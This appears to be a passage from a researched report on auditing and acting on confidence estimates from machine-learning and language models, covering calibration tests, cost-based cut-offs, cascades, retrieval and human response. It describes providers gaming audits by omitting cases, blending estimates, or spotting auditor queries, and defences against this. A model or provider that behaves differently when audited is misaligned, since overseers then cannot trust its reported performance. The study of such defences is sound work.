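The reference data have to include the cases the provider has targeted. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of these cases, the distortion became harder to detect. A random sample of 500 loan applications would include only about 11 from the targeted group, so an auditor who suspects discrimination against a group should collect extra cases from it.

Auditing reported confidence is especially difficult in lending, because an application has a known outcome only if someone granted the loan. If a lender drives a group away, its own records can't show which members would have repaid, so they may lack the evidence that would expose it. The auditor may need records from other lenders, or a rule requiring the lender to approve a random share of the applicants it calls uncertain.

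A provider that supplies its own audit data can leave out awkward cases, but if the auditor publishes the data too early, the provider can prepare for it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a cryptographic audit with over 99 per cent accuracy on data its provider already knew and get less than 30 per cent right on fresh cases from the same source. Every audit therefore needs new data, and the provider should commit to its model before seeing that data. The provider must also prove that each later prediction came from the audited model, to ensure that real applicants get that model.

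An honest provider can fail the audit. Models are often miscalibrated by accident, and abstaining can harm a group without anyone intending it, as Jones and colleagues found. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. They suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, but it is hard to choose one limit for every task. In their own results, a limit of 0.03 would pass both tampered tabular models and fail both untampered image models.

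Applying the limit to each group exposes the tampered tabular models, but it makes false alarms more likely. If a perfectly calibrated group has a confidence of 0.60 and 100 reference cases, chance alone would put its measured error above 0.03 about half the time. Reducing that to one time in twenty takes about 1,000 cases in the group. An auditor can measure the calibration of comparable models that nobody has tampered with, and then set a limit that allows for sampling error. The provider should not set the limit, because it benefits from a loose one.

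### Calibrated estimates that withhold information

A provider can also pass a calibration test while reporting less than it knows. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone. If black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the estimates are calibrated for both groups. But if most black applicants live in neighbourhoods with high default rates, the bank can use those estimates to refuse nearly all of them, including many who would repay. Lenders once refused loans by neighbourhood, a practice known as redlining. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) reports no evidence that organisations have deliberately ignored relevant information when building risk scores.

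*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) examines how much an expert with a stake in the decision can distort forecasts and still pass a calibration test. In its example, the honest forecast is an 80 per cent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one. Over ten days, these forecasts pass the test, and so do vaguer forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent, but forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent fail. In general, an expert can pass in the long run by averaging honest forecasts, but not by exaggerating them.

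Blending can benefit a seller too. Suppose that in the invented sample of 1,000 answers, the seller knows the right confidence is 0.95 for routine questions and 0.80 for rare ones, and a customer pays only for answers rated at least 0.85.

| What the seller reports | Answers sold | Wrong answers among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 for routine questions, 0.80 for rare ones | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| 0.90 for both | 600 | 60 (10%) |

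Both sets of estimates are perfectly calibrated, but with the second set the provider sells 200 more answers and the customer accepts three times as many mistakes. Confidential Guardian would not detect this, because it tests only calibration. The blended estimates have a worse Brier score, but only by 0.003 over the whole sample, and the customer would need a better set of estimates to see the difference.

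### Estimates made outside the provider

An outside estimator can supply that comparison without the provider taking part in a cryptographic protocol. It chooses the cases, arranges the grading and calculates the probability itself, so the provider can't just announce a figure. If the provider inflates all its confidence scores in the same way, recalibration on the customer's own labels corrects them. If the provider lowers confidence only for a chosen group, a correctness predictor that also sees the input and past outcomes can learn that predictions for this group are usually right.

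The provider still controls the answers, and it may treat an auditor's questions differently from a customer's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters report about Japanese regulators searching Meta's advertising library for scams. Meta monitored their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. Changing a few answers can be enough to pass an audit. In a fairness audit of 400 cases split evenly between two groups, changing two predictions can hide a gap of 1 percentage point.

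Their defence requires the provider to answer many more questions than the auditor will use. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers with a cryptographic method that hides which ones it read. To be reasonably sure of passing, a dishonest provider has to change many more answers, so it is more likely to alter one whose true value the auditor already knows. The published version tests fairness, but Godinot and colleagues say the approach works with other measures. A customer can more simply grade a random sample of answers it has already received in ordinary use, since the provider cannot know in advance which ones the customer will check.

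Outside estimators can also have an interest in the confidence they report. An estimator paid by the provider may report high confidence to keep the contract. One that also sells human review or a competing model gains when confidence looks low. Even an estimator that sells neither may report too little confidence if customers blame it for errors but not for good answers they discarded.

*Outsider Oversight* describes a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) notes that having a public body appoint the auditors reduces conflicts of interest but does not remove them, since an auditor may sell other services to the same company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends limits on such services, public registers of conflicts,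 and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

A customer can also tie the estimator's pay to its Brier score. Suppose the estimator believes that an answer has a probability q of being right but gains s·p from another source by reporting p. If the contract deducts w times the squared error, its expected payoff is

s·p − w[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)],

which is highest at p = q + s/(2w), as long as that value is between 0 and 1. To keep the distortion to 0.01, w has to be 50 times s. The same formula applies to an estimator that gains from low confidence, with s negative. This kind of contract also makes it costly to blend honest estimates into averages, which a calibration test does not. But the customer has to know roughly how large the outside interest is.

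## Deciding whether to act on a low-confidence prediction

A user who has a confidence estimate can act on the prediction, pass the case to a fallback, or discard the prediction and do nothing. The best choice depends on how high the confidence is, how serious an error would be, and how good the fallback is, so no single threshold suits every use.

### The cost rule

Suppose that using a right answer costs nothing, using a wrong one costs C, and the answer is right with probability p. Using the prediction then has an expected cost of C(1 − p). Passing the case on costs r, for a reviewer's time or a second model's fee. The fallback also gets a share e of such cases wrong, which adds Ce. The user should pass the case on when

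C(1 − p) > r + Ce,

or, equivalently, when p is below the cut-off

t = 1 − e − r/C.

Only the ratio r/C matters, so a user who can't put a price on an error may still be able to say that one mistake is as bad as five reviews.

The same rule applies when the alternative is to discard the answer. A user who does nothing makes no errors, so e is 0, and r is the benefit the user gives up. If a right answer gains G compared with doing nothing and a wrong one loses L, then r = G, C = G + L and t = L/(G + L). Someone who loses four times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should use only answers with confidence above 0.8.

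The idea goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may refuse to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule with a loss of 1 for an error and a loss of c for a refusal. The classifier should answer only when the probability of its top class is above 1 − c. At c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. Chow's c corresponds to r/C + e. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which c varies from case to case, which fits most real fallbacks better because a reviewer also finds some cases harder than others.

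Miscalibration therefore causes a loss only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the cut-off. The loss is then C times the distance between the true probability and the cut-off.

### The rule on the invented sample

In the invented sample, 600 answers have a confidence of 0.95 (90 per cent are right), 300 have 0.70 (60 per cent right) and 100 have 0.40 (50 per cent right). Each error counts as a loss of 10. The table gives the total loss under three policies, assuming that the fallback has the same error rate in every group and that the user knows the true share of right answers in each.

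| Fallback | Cut-off | Groups to use | Cost with the rule | Cost of using every answer | Cost of passing on every case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 2, no errors | 0.80 | 90% right | 1,400 | 2,300 | 2,000 |
| r = 3.5, no errors | 0.65 | 90% right | 2,000 | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| r = 2, wrong 25% of the time | 0.55 | 90% and 60% right | 2,250 | 2,300 | 4,500 |

In the first row, the reported numbers lead to the right decisions even though they are miscalibrated, because 0.95 is above 0.80 and the other two are below it.

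The answers in the second row have a reported confidence of 0.70, which is above the cut-off of 0.65, so the user accepts them, but only 60 per cent are right. Using them costs 300 × 4 = 1,200, while passing them on would cost 300 × 3.5 = 1,050. The overstated confidence therefore costs 150, which recalibration would save.

The third row shows the effect of a poor fallback. An answer that is right 60 per cent of the time has an expected cost of 4 if used and 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 if passed on, so the user should keep it. The fallback's error rate has to be measured on the cases the user would pass on. Reviewers might be wrong on 10 per cent of all cases but on 25 per cent of the difficult ones. A user who put 10 per cent into the formula would get a cut-off of 0.70 and pass on these 300 answers, again at an extra cost of 150.

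The table also shows how much a confidence estimate is worth. Without one, the user has to treat all cases alike, which costs 2,000 in the first row and 2,300 in the other two. The estimates save 600, 300 and 50 in the three rows, or 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05 per answer. In the third row, an estimator that queries the model ten times for every answer could easily cost more than it saves.

Many users limit the average error rate of the answers they use, often with a statistical guarantee. A set of answers can meet that limit and still include some that aren't worth using. With a limit of 20 per cent, a user could accept 900 answers in the sample, but the last 300 are wrong 40 per cent of the time. If r is 2 and the fallback is perfect, each of those 300 costs twice as much to use as to pass on. It is better to set the cut-off from the costs and then report the resulting average error rate.

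### Costs that differ between cases

The cut-off should change with the stakes. If a review costs 2 and always gives the right answer, the cut-off is 0.80 for a payment where a mistake would cost 10, and 0.99 for one where it would cost 200. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 is therefore good enough for the first payment but not for the second. A provider that returns only "confident" or "not confident" sets one cut-off for all its customers.

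Different mistakes on the same case can also have different costs. Suppose that missing a melanoma costs 100, treating a harmless mole as a melanoma costs 5, and a specialist's opinion costs 3 and is always right. If a classifier gives "harmless mole" a probability of 0.92, acting on that prediction has an expected cost of 0.08 × 100 = 8, so the patient should see the specialist. If it gives "melanoma" the same probability, the expected cost is 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, and the clinic can act on the prediction.

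The general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) is to choose the label with the lowest expected loss, unless refusing has a lower one. This requires a probability for every class. With two classes, an outsider who has only a confidence estimate can get the same result by using a separate C for each predicted label. In the example, the cut-off is 0.97 for "harmless mole" and 0.40 for "melanoma".

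### When to use a low-confidence prediction anyway

A low-confidence answer is often good enough when errors do little harm. If C is 3 and r is 2, the cut-off with a perfect fallback is 0.33, so the user should accept every answer in the invented sample. Suggested tags for a photo collection might be an example.

A low-confidence prediction can also be the best answer available. Even a free fallback makes things worse if its error rate on these cases is above 1 − p, the prediction's own chance of being wrong. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a cascade of three judges, models that look for false or unsupported statements in text. The strongest judge goes first, and the cases about which it is least confident go to the later judges. For three types of error, accuracy was highest when the first judge passed on 20 to 30 per cent of cases, so a judge that was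 weaker overall could still help with the cases the first was unsure about. For another type, passing on cases lowered accuracy at every proportion tested.

A low score may also give little information about the case. If about 65 per cent of answers are right at every score from 0.2 to 0.6, the score doesn't discriminate in that range. Setting aside the answers at 0.2 while using those at 0.6 then means losing answers that are just as likely to be right. The user should treat the whole range as one group with a confidence of 0.65.

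Before discarding a doubtful answer, the user should consider checking it, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. If a check costs v and always shows whether the answer is right, then checking first and passing on only the wrong answers costs v + (1 − p)(r + Ce). This is less than passing on every case if

v < p(r + Ce).

Suppose an answer has a confidence of 0.2, an expert would need 60 minutes to solve the problem without errors, and checking the answer takes 5 minutes. The check is worthwhile because it takes less time than the 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes it is expected to save. Checking low-confidence answers matters most for hard questions, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam, where Pinocchio gave many correct answers a low confidence.

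### When to distrust a high confidence

High confidence deserves a second look in several situations:

- The user knows something that the estimator doesn't. In the invented sample, answers at 0.95 are right only 80 per cent of the time on rare questions. If r is 1.5 and the fallback is perfect, the cut-off is 0.85, so the user should pass on the 200 rare ones, which saves 100.
- The cut-off is higher than the labels can support. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the cut-off is 0.999. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a group of answers meets it takes 2,995 independent cases without an error.
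- The inputs or the model have changed since the last check, as when Terven and colleagues moved their filters to unfamiliar questions.
- The party that reports the confidence gains if the user accepts the answer.
- Errors are likely to come in batches. If a model misreads one supplier's layout, it may get hundreds of that supplier's invoices wrong. The cost rule minimises the average cost, which isn't enough for a user who could not survive one very large loss.

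### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

The costs of the decisions can also serve as a test of the estimates. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose such a test for language models that state their own confidence. Their Behavioral Alignment Score gives a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). With these values, the best cut-off is t. At t = 0.9, for example, one error cancels out nine right answers. The user accepts an answer if its stated confidence s is at least t. Averaging over all values of t between 0 and 1 gives each answer a score of

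- s if it is right
- s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

The expected score for an answer is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest at s = p, so BAS is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. At a stated confidence of 0.95, a right answer scores 0.95 and a wrong one scores −2.05. A wrong answer at 0.99 scores −3.62, and at exactly 1 the penalty is infinite. Ignoring the model scores 0, so a negative BAS means that users, averaged over all values of t, would do better ignoring the model than trusting its stated confidence.

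The invented sample scores 0.470 with its original estimates and 0.487 after perfect recalibration. Reporting 0.77 for every answer scores 0.432.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, all older than the current generation, on SimpleQA's factual questions, medical exam questions and competition mathematics. Every model's BAS was positive on the medical questions, between 0.39 and 0.76, and negative on SimpleQA, where it ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 down to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini.

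Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium scored almost the same there on the usual measures. Their ECEs were 0.681 and 0.688, and the areas under their curves of error rate against coverage were 0.75 and 0.74. But their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had a stated confidence close to 1.

Asking a model for three candidate answers with a probability for each, then keeping the most probable, improved BAS for all five models the researchers tried it on. Llama's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. The method takes only one request, so an outsider can easily test it.

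Isotonic regression on a labelled sample raised the five models' scores from between −3.86 and −0.66 to about zero.

| SimpleQA | Right | BAS before | BAS after | BAS if every answer gets the model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
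| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and each model's accuracy. Its values are so close to the recalibrated scores that the user seems to have learned little from recalibration beyond how rarely these models are right. Knowing this prevents serious mistakes but doesn't help the user find the right answers.

BAS and the Brier score both come from decision problems, although Wu and colleagues present BAS as the only one of the measures they compare that does. If C is 1, the fallback is perfect and r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average loss per answer is half the Brier score plus half the error rate. The two scores count different users, and BAS includes those for whom an error is thousands of times worse than a right answer is good, which explains its huge penalties. Someone who knows their own C, r and e needs neither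 score and can compute the total loss on a labelled sample.

### Supervisors

In software, a component called a supervisor can apply the cut-off. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) describes a supervisor that receives each prediction's uncertainty, lets the system use the prediction if the uncertainty is low enough, and otherwise starts a fallback. In their later study, Weiss and Tonella give examples of fallbacks. A self-driving car can turn on its warning lights and stop slowly, a diagnostic system can hand the image to a doctor, and a customer service system can ask for more information and try again. They also note that a wrong prediction doesn't always make the whole system fail. C should therefore be the average harm a wrong prediction does after the rest of the system has reacted to it.

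Weiss and Tonella set the threshold from an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 10 per cent, rather than from costs. They choose the threshold so that the supervisor rejects about that share of the correctly predicted cases in a validation sample. They argue that tuning the threshold on the errors in such a sample would be unsafe, because those errors may not resemble the ones the system will meet in use.

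The table shows the results with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, using the highest class probability as the confidence score.

| Images | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, accepted cases | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 99% | 88% |
| The same, corrupted | 74% | 96% | 48% |
| Traffic signs | 81% | 97% | 75% |
| The same, corrupted | 79% | 97% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 74% | 84% | 79% |
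| The same, corrupted | 50% | 75% | 54% |

The supervisor kept accuracy high on the corrupted digits by rejecting 52 per cent of them instead of 12 per cent. A car can stop more often in fog, but reviewers hired to check one case in eight could not suddenly check one in two. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, the supervisor rejected more than twice as many cases as before, but a quarter of the accepted predictions were still wrong.

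A false-alarm limit can also lead to a threshold far from the lowest-cost one. In the invented sample, rejecting the answers at 0.40 discards 50 of the 770 right answers, or 6 per cent. Rejecting those at 0.70 as well raises the loss to 30 per cent, which a limit of 10 per cent doesn't allow. With C = 10, r = 2 and a perfect fallback, staying within the limit costs 2,000, compared with 1,400 for the cost rule. The limit makes sense for a system that has to keep running, or when nobody can estimate the cost of an error.

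### Limited reviewer time

When there are more doubtful cases than reviewers can handle, the ones to review are those with the largest expected saving,

C(1 − p) − r − Ce.

The cases most worth reviewing are those with the lowest confidence only if C, r and e are the same for every case. If a wrong payment loses the full amount, a payment of 5,000 with a confidence of 0.97 has an expected loss of 150, and a payment of 100 with a confidence of 0.60 has an expected loss of 40. A reviewer who makes no mistakes and has time for only one case should check the larger payment.

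In the invented sample, with C = 10, r = 2 and a perfect fallback, 400 cases go to review under the cost rule. If the reviewers have time for only 100, they should review the group whose predictions are right half the time. The total cost then rises from 1,400 to 2,000, so each of the 300 missing reviews would have saved 2 after subtracting its own cost. A manager could therefore pay up to 2 above the usual cost of each of those reviews without increasing the total cost.

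A better confidence score has the same effect as more reviewers. *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen, 2023) tested this on a system that reads invoices for Basware, a Finnish software company. Six models locate five important fields on each invoice, such as the total and the tax. The system processes the invoice automatically if its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends it to a person.

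Their estimator has three stages. For each field, a small neural network compares the six models' heatmaps of the value's likely location. A set of decision trees (XGBoost) combines the networks' features with simple statistics on all five fields and predicts whether the output for the whole invoice is correct. Beta calibration then converts that prediction to a probability. The researchers used about 240,000 invoices with known answers and kept a tenth for testing.

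AUROC rose from 0.795 with the old confidence score to 0.911. At the error rate Basware already accepted, the share of invoices processed automatically would rise from 65.6 to 73.2 per cent, leaving 22 per cent fewer for people to inspect. The general predictor of Xiao and colleagues also allowed more coverage at a fixed error limit.

The error rate is a share of the automated invoices, so automating more invoices would also increase the number of mistakes that go undetected, by about 12 per cent. The figures are estimates from test invoices, not live use, and the sample included only single-page invoices with a layout the system recognised. A customer couldn't build this estimator without Basware's help, because it requires the models' heatmaps.

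### Cascades to a larger model

In a cascade, a smaller, cheaper model answers first, and a larger, more expensive one takes over when the first model's confidence is low. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) derives the same cost rule for this case, using the larger model's average error rate as e. The cut-off depends on the larger model's error rate and price but not on the smaller model. So a customer can replace the smaller model and keep the same cut-off, as long as the new model's confidence is calibrated and the cases passed on are about as hard as before.

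Cascades can save a lot of money. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used pairs of small and large models from three developers to mark students' work. It chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa, a measure of agreement with the reference marks that corrects for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's. This cut costs by 76 per cent for Claude, 49 per cent for GPT and 81 per cent for Gemini, compared with always using the large model. The paper chose the thresholds on the same data it used to report the results, although a cross-check suggested this made little difference.

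In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight language models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than choosing a single model. For users who need a limit on the error rate, *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with prediction sets.

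A score that is good at spotting the small model's errors can still be a poor guide to when the large model will help. Bouchard splits the benefit of passing on low-confidence cases, compared with passing on the same number at random, into two AUROC terms. Averaged over all possible shares of cases passed on, the benefit can be written as

a(1 − a)(A − ½) − b(1 − b)(B − ½).

Here a and b are the accuracies of the small and large models, and A and B are the AUROCs of the same score for the small and large models' answers, respectively. Suppose the small model is right 70 per cent of the time, the large one 80 per cent, and A is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the large model's errors, B is 0.5 and the benefit is 6.3 percentage points. If the score mostly reflects how hard a question is for any model, B might be 0.7, and the benefit falls to 3.1 points because many of the hard questions go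 to a large model that also gets them wrong.

Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, therefore estimate both models' chances before passing a question on. They used Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions:

1. The small model answers, and the system records how probable each option looked at several of the model's internal layers.
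2. A tiny separate model reads the question and estimates how likely the large model is to be right.
3. A classifier combines the two and estimates the chance that the small model is wrong and the large one right.
4. If that chance is high enough, the question goes to the large model.

Using both sources of information reduced the number of questions passed on by up to 42.5 per cent. The first step needs access to the small model's internal layers, and Warren and Dras trained the tiny model using the large model's output probabilities on past questions. An outsider can therefore use the method as published only if the small model's weights are published and the large model returns probabilities. The classifier's target leaves out the harm done by passing on a question that the small model would get right and the large one wrong. The cost rule includes this harm, since (1 − p) − e equals the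 chance that passing the question on corrects a wrong answer minus the chance that it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### Looking things up when confidence is low

A fallback can also be the same model with more information. In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. To save time, some systems do this only when the model's confidence in its first answer is low. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 medical questions. The confidence score was the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options.

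| Questions | Right without retrieval | Right with retrieval | AUROC of the confidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Retrieval helped most on the specialist questions, where the score did not separate right answers from wrong ones. She and colleagues tried every threshold in steps of 0.05, and the best one triggered retrieval for every question. They also tried four corrections to the score, but none helped, and the highest AUROC with a correction was 0.507. Only 74 of the 500 answers were right, so an AUROC of 0.506 is compatible with a true value from about 0.43 to 0.58, and even 0.58 would be a weak signal.

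When five newer and larger models were also asked to state their confidence, AUROC on the specialist questions ranged from 0.408 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Question difficulty explains only part of these low scores, because stated confidence from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 was also close to useless on MedQA.

Better confidence estimates would have added little on the specialist questions, however, because a model that is wrong 85 per cent of the time needs the fallback in nearly every case. By the paper's count, retrieval turned 13 right answers into wrong ones there. (The paper's counts don't quite match the accuracies in the table.) A perfect confidence score would have protected those 13 answers, a gain of about 2.6 percentage points over always retrieving.

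The cost rule leads to the same policy without a score for each question. If a search costs almost nothing, the user only has to compare the error rates with and without it. On the specialist questions, the error rate is 74 per cent with retrieval and 85 per cent without, which favours always retrieving. On the MMLU-Pro questions, it is 21 per cent with retrieval and 19 per cent without, so never retrieving is slightly better. She et al. recommend retrieving by default when nobody has tested the confidence score on the intended questions. That is sensible if searches cost little, but a small labelled sample would also show whether retrieval helps. Their document collection came from MedQA's training questions, so a collection suited to specialists might have helped more.

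### How people use a displayed confidence

When a person makes the final decision, a confidence estimate has an effect only if that person responds to it. Recent experiments suggest this response is often weak. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people advised by an AI system were only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale more confident in their own decisions when the system's certainty was high. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with AI systems and found that confidence did not strongly predict when they switched.

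People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they see the outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants 50 answers from a supposed AI system, each with a confidence score, and asked whether each answer was right. Participants had only the score to judge by, and after each judgement they learned whether the answer was right. The system was right half the time, but its scores followed a different pattern in each group of participants.

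| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first ten answers | Correct judgements, last ten answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher for wrong answers) | 42% | 69% |

Among participants given reversed scores, 44 per cent still judged no more than 60 per cent of the later answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups.

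These conditions were unusually good for learning. By design, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC of about 0.998), so participants only had to find the right cut-off. With an AUROC of 0.8, many confident answers would have been wrong and many doubtful ones right, making the pattern harder to see. Learning would also be harder for a loan officer who waits a year for each outcome and so gets hardly any feedback.

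Calibrated numbers alone may not change what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, gave people forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay, then asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts.

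Correcting for how people perceive probabilities did help. According to prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses, people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If people react to a reported 90 per cent as if it were 80 per cent, the system reports 90 when the true figure is 80. This correction significantly raised the correlation between people's decisions and the system's forecasts, although their stated trust in the system stayed the same.

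A higher correlation doesn't prove that people made better decisions. The correction also makes the displayed numbers wrong on purpose, so anyone who puts them into the cost rule will use too many doubtful answers. People who see enough outcomes may also learn to discount the exaggeration, as Li and Steyvers' participants did. An organisation that knows its costs can avoid the problem by applying the cut-off in software, so that reviewers receive the cases that need their attention without having to interpret a probability. The reviewers' error rate should then come from a test under the same conditions, including whether they see the model's answer, because seeing it may make them more likely to repeat its mistake.
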